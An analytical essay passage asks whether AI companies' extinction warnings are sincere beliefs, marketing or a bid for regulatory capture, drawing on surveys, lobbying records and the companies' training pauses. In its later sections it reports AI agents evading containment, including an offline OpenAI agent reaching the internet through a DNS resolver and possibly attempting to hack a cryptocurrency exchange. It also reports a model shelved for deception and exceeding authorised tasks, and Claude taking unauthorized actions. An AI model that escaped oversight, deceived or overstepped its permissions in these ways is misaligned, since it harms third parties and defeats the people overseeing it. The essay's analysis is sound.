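The wording also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the result does not mean that half of researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying. In the 2023 survey from the same series, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on which version of the question they saw. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered one version, and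 a mean of 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. A writer could therefore make researchers sound calm by quoting the 5% or alarmed by quoting the 51%. Alexander's "over half" is at the alarmed end, and he does not say which version of the question it comes from.

Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. Alexander gives no response rate for 2024. In 2023 the organisers, AI Impacts, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, or 15%. If half the respondents to a survey were worried, but worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, only a third of all the researchers would be worried. If they were three times as likely to reply, only a quarter would be. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce this bias and cites another large survey of researchers with a response rate of only 4%. Self-selection can have a large effect,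 as the public event at Harvard shows. Before it began, people who had chosen to attend gave an average probability of 50.5%, three times the researchers' average, although part of that gap could come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys.

Even a quarter would be thousands of experts, most of whom have no AI company to promote. That is enough to refute the idea that companies made the danger up, but it doesn't establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". Some respondents in 2023 were asked about the next 100 years and others were given no time limit, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten. A researcher who sees a 10% risk spread evenly over a century puts the risk for the coming decade at about 1%, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's estimate.

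Newer surveys also find concern outside the companies. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack could cause that loss without killing anybody. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

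Alexander's individual examples are less independent than he suggests. He describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, as unaffiliated with any major AI company. That is fair for Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak about the danger, as Alexander mentions. Hinton's warnings since then have not been Google's marketing, but he formed his views partly inside the industry, as did Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he is not worried.

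### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's best evidence that the warnings were not deliberately invented is a 62-page record of a conversation dated 27 October 2013. Dario Amodei took part, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They discussed the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, which was already working on this danger. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic later, and Alexander says Amodei was not working in technology at the time of the conversation.

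The date of the document matters more than its contents, because someone who invented a fear in 2023 to sell chatbots would have had no reason to discuss it in October 2013. But Alexander also claims that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" back then, and a discussion of a nonprofit's strategy is weak evidence for that. It shows that Amodei took the subject seriously, not that he thought disaster was likely or close, or that he held the views he now gives to newspapers.

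In 2017 Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, on a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He worried that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Alexander quotes Hedley recalling in the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell in 2017, and an internal argument could not have impressed the public.

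This is strong evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but much weaker evidence about the rest of OpenAI. Alexander writes that Amodei led a faction that put safety first, and that Brockman's more commercial faction usually won. So OpenAI contained people who believed the warnings and people who mostly wanted to beat competitors, and outsiders could not tell from a public statement which group had wanted it published.

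### Sincere beliefs that suit the business

Alexander is answering the accusation of a plot, which several critics never made. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. People often ask why anyone would build a technology that might kill everyone, and Seymour answers, "The risk is the justification", meaning that if careful people don't build it, careless people will. He points out that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

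If that is right, the critics should expect Amodei to have had these fears early on. Believing that AI is dangerous can lead someone to warn about it, and also to start an AI company and raise billions for it because they think the careful company has to stay in front.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is not sceptical about AI's power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a strategy he says Alexander wants to keep open, in which the good companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful competitors are about to catch up. He thinks this amounts in practice to the cruder view that America must win the race because its enemies would misuse the technology, though the tone is very different. The two plans also look alike to an investor, since both need a lot of money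 quickly.

Beliefs of this kind can become common in a company without anyone deceiving anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher in ten thinks AI is extremely dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it first. If people with this view are five times as likely as others to join a particular company, they will make up 36% of its researchers. If the company then promotes them at twice the rate of their colleagues, they will be just over half of its managers. Researchers who think AI is extremely dangerous and that nobody should build it will mostly work elsewhere. Investors may add to the effect, because a founder who expects AI to transform the world has a more appealing pitch than one who expects modest improvements to office software.

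A belief that spreads because it is useful can still be true, but the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They have seen unreleased models and may know things that outsiders do not. But a few companies hired them, partly for believing that AI is enormously important, so they are not 1,171 independent sources for that belief. They are sincere, but they could still be mistaken.

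### Does danger actually sell?

The plot would be "incredibly dumb", as Alexander puts it, if warnings drove away more money than they brought in. The evidence on this is limited to polls, which measure opinion, and company finances, which depend on many other things. A good test would show a warning to a random half of a group of business buyers or investors and compare what the two halves then did with their money.

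Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI products and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertised uses include organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. AI companies therefore seem to think that helpfulness sells better than doom to ordinary customers. This counts against the idea that fear attracts consumers, but not against the idea that it attracts investors, who don't base large investments on commercials.

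The behaviour of other industries also suggests that most companies expect danger to hurt sales. Kayser-Bril recalls that American cigarette makers met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of accidents. He presents the AI companies' behaviour as a radically new strategy, but his examples support the first interpretation at least as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the harm cigarettes cause was never a sign that they worked well, whereas an AI model's ability to cause harm might be a sign that it is capable enough to be worth buying.

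Polls show that people can fear AI and still use it. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, cited in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. But the survey gives no evidence that fear makes people start using AI. They could be using chatbots despite the fear, or could have answered the question about extinction without much thought.

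Fear seems to go with a wish for restraint. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll taken soon after the September warnings, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A company that wanted to move fast and sell to everyone would be unlikely to try to create that mood. But each poll measured opinion at only one point in time, and people had other reasons to want a slowdown, including concern for their jobs.

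The financial evidence is no better. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and says it has worked brilliantly, at the expense of industries that investors expect AI to disrupt. But investors who sell a company's shares because they expect AI to replace its product are reacting to a claim about ability, and they would sell even if the AI were perfectly safe.

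Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a company's share price just before and just after it, then subtracting the movement of the whole market. They cannot do this for the best-known warnings, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 or when Hubinger and Coxon spoke in September. Even with traded shares, the Mythos announcement would have been a bad test, because it combined a warning with a large advance in ability, and nobody could have told which one investors were responding to.

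Slower changes are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously while its executives were giving their warnings, but Todd found that its models were also improving faster than almost anyone had forecast. The autumn of 2026 allows a rough comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, since the September warnings were about both companies. Afterwards, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history, while OpenAI's revenue stalled and it lowered its fundraising target. OpenAI insiders blamed a disappointing model, and if the warnings were good for business, they did not help OpenAI much. Alarm may also frighten investors away. In early November Digital Journal ran the headline "Tech firms suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears", although the causes given in headlines about share prices are often guesses.

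Critics often point out that a warning came just before a company raised money, but AI companies are nearly always about to raise money. A company that holds three funding rounds a year, with two months of negotiation for each, spends half the year negotiating, so about half its warnings would fall in those months even if it timed them at random.

### Companies that warn little

If warnings were an effective way to sell AI, companies with similar products should all be giving them. Meta has spent heavily on AI but has said much less about extinction than OpenAI or Anthropic. LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, openly dismissed the idea. Meta does boast about its technology's power, as Doctorow's example shows, but it boasts to investors about selling things. Kayser-Bril reports that when plaintiffs accused Meta of designing addictive products, its experts argued that the evidence of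 harm was too weak.

A defender of the marketing theory can explain Meta's silence. Meta pays for much of its AI work out of advertising profits, so it has less need to excite outside investors. It also let anyone download many of its models, which would have been hard to do while calling them a threat to humanity. On this view, companies warn of catastrophe only when it suits their business. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because warnings and silence both count as marketing.

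A simpler explanation is that companies say what their leaders believe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, and Anthropic warns the most, while LeCun thought it was nonsense and Meta said little. LeCun's new company does need outside investors, and he still says he isn't worried. According to Alexander, it is worth $3 billion. This is only one company, and its valuation is tiny beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it shows that a well-known researcher can raise a lot of money for AI without warning of catastrophe.

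Staff at companies that say little about catastrophe may also be worried about it. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta appointed chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks" in a comment added to *Pacing the Frontier*. Like researchers elsewhere, Zhao has a financial interest in seeming to work on something momentous. But Meta has mostly avoided the subject, so the comment is hard to explain as part of the company's sales strategy.

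## Do the warnings win companies favourable regulation?

Warnings that do little for sales could still benefit a company if they persuade legislators to write rules that hurt its competitors. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture".

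### How an industry can gain from rules

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly benefits them. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars will not. The favours companies can win this way include barriers against new competitors. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

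In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why regulation that favours companies often has respectable supporters. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted them because they shut legal sellers for a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers. A single company can also have both motives, believing that regulation would make AI safer and expecting to profit from it.

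The theory predicts that large AI companies will support rules that cost every company about the same amount, whatever its size. Suppose outside testing costs each developer $30 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but 6% of a year's revenue for a company with sales of $500 million. It also predicts that large companies that don't release their models' weights will support rules that are hard for open-weight models to meet. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it if a regulator objects.

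A company can also capture regulation by getting a weak law passed to block a stronger one. This is nearly the opposite strategy, and critics have accused Anthropic of both.

### Licences in Washington, objections elsewhere

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023, OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. As OpenAI had wanted, the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

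These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for very powerful models, while the AI Act would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. But OpenAI still supported a rule that wouldn't have burdened its business at the time and opposed one that would have.

California's SB 1047 was a better test of the theory. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted rules that only large companies had to follow. Amodei recalled in a December 2026 post that the big companies hated the bill far more than they hate most legislation, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Meta had a particular reason to oppose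 the bill, since it made developers partly responsible for altered copies of their models.

Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to penalise companies mainly after harm had occurred, rather than for poor precautions. After legislators accepted some of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. In his post, Amodei says he personally wrote several alternative designs for the bill and most of the letter proposing amendments, because he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one big AI company was neutral. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic weakened a law that was about to bind it, but if it had only wanted to avoid regulation, it could have joined the other companies in opposing the bill.

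SB 53, which became law in California in 2025, mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and complying took fairly little extra work because the company already published most of what the law required. OpenAI also published much of this already, but it did not endorse the bill and asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal arrangements instead.

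Amodei says in his post that Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing what he calls the strongest state law, in Illinois. He was defending his company, but state legislators know who lobbied them and could contradict him, so inventing this would have been risky.

### Spending on elections

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. These totals don't show how much went on AI, or whether a company lobbied for or against a rule. Election spending is more informative because the groups involved have clearer aims.

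The largest is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, whose network backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026, according to the *New York Times*.

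Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's analysis of election records, reports that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent 42% of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

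The groups then became more cautious, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026, the Intercept's original article) attributes to a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports similar results for the AI and cryptocurrency groups, which together spent $250 million. Republicans did badly overall, so these defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for their views on AI.

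Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Anthropic was one of Public First's funders, so the phrase did not refer to the whole industry. Companies that wanted the same favours from government would be unlikely to fund opposing campaigns.

### The draft that leaked

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. The draft is better evidence than a public essay of what the company would settle for, because Anthropic did not write it to impress the public.

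Anthropic's draft AI safety bill let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

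Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer from a block, but not the harm to the public from leaving the model alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape control.

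Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. That is hard to reconcile with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay behind the draft, which compares political institutions, for their slowness, to a tree that takes all day to say hello.

Sacks's theory does not explain this draft well. A company trying to burden its competitors would want strict standards and a powerful regulator, and Anthropic asked for neither. The draft fits the other kind of capture, in which a mild federal law blocks stricter state ones. It also fits a simpler explanation, which Hashim takes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that Anthropic worried less about the government being unable to enforce the rules against everyone than about the government using them against Anthropic. The company had some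 reason to worry, because it was already in conflict with the Trump administration.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language at the request of a few offices, and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people treat a bill a company circulates as what it is asking for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes. In December Amodei accepted responsibility for the overly broad limits on state laws and admitted he had never read the draft. He also argued that a regulator who can block models freely may be more lenient than one who has to go to court. That may sometimes be true, but it doesn't explain why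 the court should weigh only one side's losses.

### Amodei's five principles

The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are considerably stricter than those in the October draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the new proposals. The first would require developers to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The table covers the other four and treats the government's power to block models separately from testing. Amodei did not say who would pay for what, so the table's entries are inferences.

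| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Who would gain, besides the public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by government or licensed outside bodies | All frontier developers, and the smaller ones most in proportion to revenue | Testing bodies, and developers that already pay for similar tests |
| Evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's | Developers that now keep outsiders out | Anthropic, which has already let some in |
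| Government power to block risky training, internal use or release | Whoever has the most dangerous model, and developers of open-weight models | Competitors of a company whose model the government blocks |
| A wait before a much stronger model can help build the next | Probably the company in the lead | Companies close behind it |
| A limit on how fast the whole industry advances | Companies trying to catch up, and customers who want better models | The company in the lead |

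Requirements for testing and inside evaluators fit Sacks's theory reasonably well. Anthropic already has some of both, so a law would raise its costs less than those of a competitor starting from nothing. But inside evaluators could find evidence that damages Anthropic, as outside investigators did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and under the law the company could no longer end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

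The power to block models does not fit well with the idea that the warnings win companies favourable regulation. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, so it would be among the first companies the government might stop, and it has quarrelled with the administration that would have this power. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but that would protect Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic.

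Amodei would apply the wait, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but he does not say greater than what. Whether the proposal favours Anthropic depends on how the eventual bill defines that comparison. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a competitor and the wait is 75 days. If the baseline is the best existing model, Anthropic has to wait but the competitor does not when it reaches the same level three months later, so Anthropic's lead shrinks to 15 days. If the baseline is each developer's own previous model, both companies wait and Anthropic stays 90 days ahead.

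The limit on the industry's pace gives critics their best argument. The leading company gains if nobody can move quickly, and saves money if competitors stop forcing it to spend more on each new model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Amodei writes that Anthropic can improve other companies' behaviour more easily when it leads, so he has a moral reason as well as a commercial one to want the lead.

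Amodei would combine these rules with a ban on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. These measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic very little harm. His non-commercial reason for them is that an American law cannot slow down a Chinese company. But a company that only wanted protection from cheap Chinese models would ask for the same measures, so the request is weak evidence of his motives.

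Amodei also rejected two favours that a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. The position on states reverses much of the October draft. He changed it after a public backlash and gave up nothing by writing it, so it will be more credible if it appears in the next bill Anthropic gives to Congress.

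### Sacks's case and the replies to it

Sacks called the proposals "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and argued that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. His point is sound even if Amodei is honest, because a sincere company will also tend to propose rules it knows it can meet.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, described regulatory capture in six steps. Chief executives draft laws to regulate themselves, they fund politicians, the politicians pass the laws, regulators get broad discretion, the industry shapes how regulators use that discretion, and consumers lose. He thought AI had reached about the third step. Amodei had just given him good evidence for the first two by describing how he drafted legislation and Anthropic funded a counterweight to Leading the Future. The third had not happened at the federal level, where VandeHei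 and Allen note that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. The companies had only signed a voluntary accord by then, they add.

The usual reply is that size thresholds exempt small companies. Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, so the business in Sacks's example, which adapts a small model to sort its invoices, would have nothing to do unless Congress drafted the law badly. But the competitors that worry Anthropic are companies just behind the frontier, and those would be above the threshold. A fixed threshold also catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. Legislators could raise the threshold regularly, but then the law would miss small developers whose models had become dangerous.

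A better reply is that many people with no AI company to protect want stricter rules than the companies do. Hashim, Calvin and Mowshowitz all attacked Anthropic's draft for being too weak, and many AI researchers want frontier development slowed or stopped. In Yandle's story the Baptists and the bootleggers support the same law, but here the critics in the Baptists' position were furious about the draft from Anthropic, the supposed bootlegger. Their support for regulation shows that the case for it does not depend on Anthropic, although it can't show that Anthropic's version is fair to competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) similarly argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

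Sacks prefers to let the courts discipline AI companies through product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The advantage of liability is that no company can write the rules in advance. But a small company that causes a billion-dollar disaster can go bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less than it restrains a large one. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

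The people who make the charge have interests too. In 2025 the *New York Times* counted more than 400 investments by Sacks and his firm in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected its suggestion of a conflict of interest. An investor with many small AI companies would gain if Congress rejected rules with high fixed costs. Sacks also speaks for an administration that opposes regulation, and he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". On the other side, organisations that evaluate AI models would get more work and influence if testing became compulsory.

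### Company by company

Anthropic has spent money lobbying for more regulation than its competitors wanted. It has also tried to soften bills in ways that protected it, most clearly in the October draft. If Anthropic meant its warnings to win favours from Washington, the plan has gone badly. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. The next month, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a law, though President Trump could veto it. The record fits a company that wants real rules but also wants them to suit it, so legislators have good reason to consider Anthropic's views without letting it write the bill.

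OpenAI's lobbying is less consistent with its public statements. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Brockman was a major donor to the network that campaigns against state AI rules. His donations were personal, and he may sincerely believe that only national or international rules make sense. But OpenAI has usually supported rules that were distant or voluntary and resisted binding ones that were about to pass. This looks more like an ordinary company avoiding regulation than one using fear to obtain it.

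Google has followed a milder version of the same pattern. It opposed SB 1047, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which would not constrain Google until governments agreed on its terms.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have been the most consistent in saying little about catastrophe, or dismissing it, while spending heavily to elect politicians who favour light regulation. Any influence they have gained in Washington did not come from warning that AI might kill everyone.

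## Do companies act as if they believed their warnings?

A company can campaign for laws against reckless AI development without slowing its own work. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training and held back models they could have sold. This is better evidence that they believe their warnings than anything they wrote, provided that a company that didn't believe the warnings would have found the same steps too expensive. The costs, witnesses and motives in the table are inferences.

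| Act | Likely cost | Who could confirm it | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Later releases of future models | Staff and computing suppliers | Repairing its security; explaining away a poor training run |
| OpenAI stops running its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | 11 days of research | Staff and suppliers | Avoiding more break-ins and lawsuits |
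| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A month or more of extra sales | Anyone, but only OpenAI has the test results | Avoiding an unreliable product |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | Staff and evaluators working inside the company | A normal gap between runs; pleasing legislators |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Slower research after each new model | Staff and inside evaluators | Promoting the longer wait it wants for everyone |
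| Anthropic holds back new frontier models from general release | Sales of those models | Customers, who can't see the reason | A shortage of computing power; fear of liability |

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the company's first pause: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) had reported ten days earlier that some internal work on Astra had stopped.

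The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. Some of that work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The pause therefore did OpenAI little immediate harm.

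However, OpenAI was under pressure to keep going. Yicai reports that between the first and second quarters, the company's revenue grew from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some readers of the announcement suspected a marketing exercise, or a new way for laboratories to excuse disappointing training runs. Outsiders couldn't rule out either, and OpenAI would have had little to lose by making such an excuse, because the Hugging Face attack was already public.

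OpenAI's new monitoring is harder to dismiss as a show. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it requires about 20% more computing. A company that spends $1 billion on running the models it monitors would pay another $200 million. The 20% is OpenAI's own estimate, but a recurring expense of this size is better evidence that a company believes its warnings than a pause that ends after two weeks.

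Despite these precautions, on 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. OpenAI's Micah Carroll said that "all inference for our most capable models" had stopped, meaning that the company was not running them at all (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

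A company with no fear of human extinction would probably have stopped too. OpenAI's repairs had just failed, its agents had already attacked other organisations, and another break-in would have been very hard to defend in court. The halt shows that OpenAI took the danger of another break-in seriously, but it is weak evidence that the company believes its larger warnings.

Outsiders had one limited way to check the halt, which was to look for the traces agents leave when they reach the internet. Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Similar traces from later that month would have cast doubt on OpenAI's account, although agents that stayed inside its systems would have left none. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that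 in October OpenAI went further and cut off internet access for frontier models during training.

On 28 September, during the halt, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

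Not releasing GPT-6.1 was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's three decisions. If a new model would have raised the company's annualised revenue of about $50 billion by 10%, each month without it cost roughly $400 million in revenue. But the faults Jain and the *Journal* described would have made GPT-6.1 a bad product, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company worried only about losing customers might have made the same choice. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, outsiders can't test whether GPT-6.2 behaves any better.

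### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more informative because, by his account, no incident forced it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei said the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

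Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's two pauses had already taken about 25 days, so by this count Anthropic gave up about 17 days of its lead over OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the companies stopped different kinds of work and OpenAI's largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks.

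A commenter called Archimedes responded to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) by asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. If so, the "delay" would be an ordinary gap between runs. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. That risk would deter an outright lie, but a whistleblower would have nothing to expose if the delay were real and merely came at a convenient time.

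Anthropic's transfer of staff is harder to explain this way. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company trying only to build its next model faster would want to keep these people where they were. But part of their new work is commercially useful, because better security stops competitors from stealing the model. Anthropic would want that even if it thought AI was harmless.

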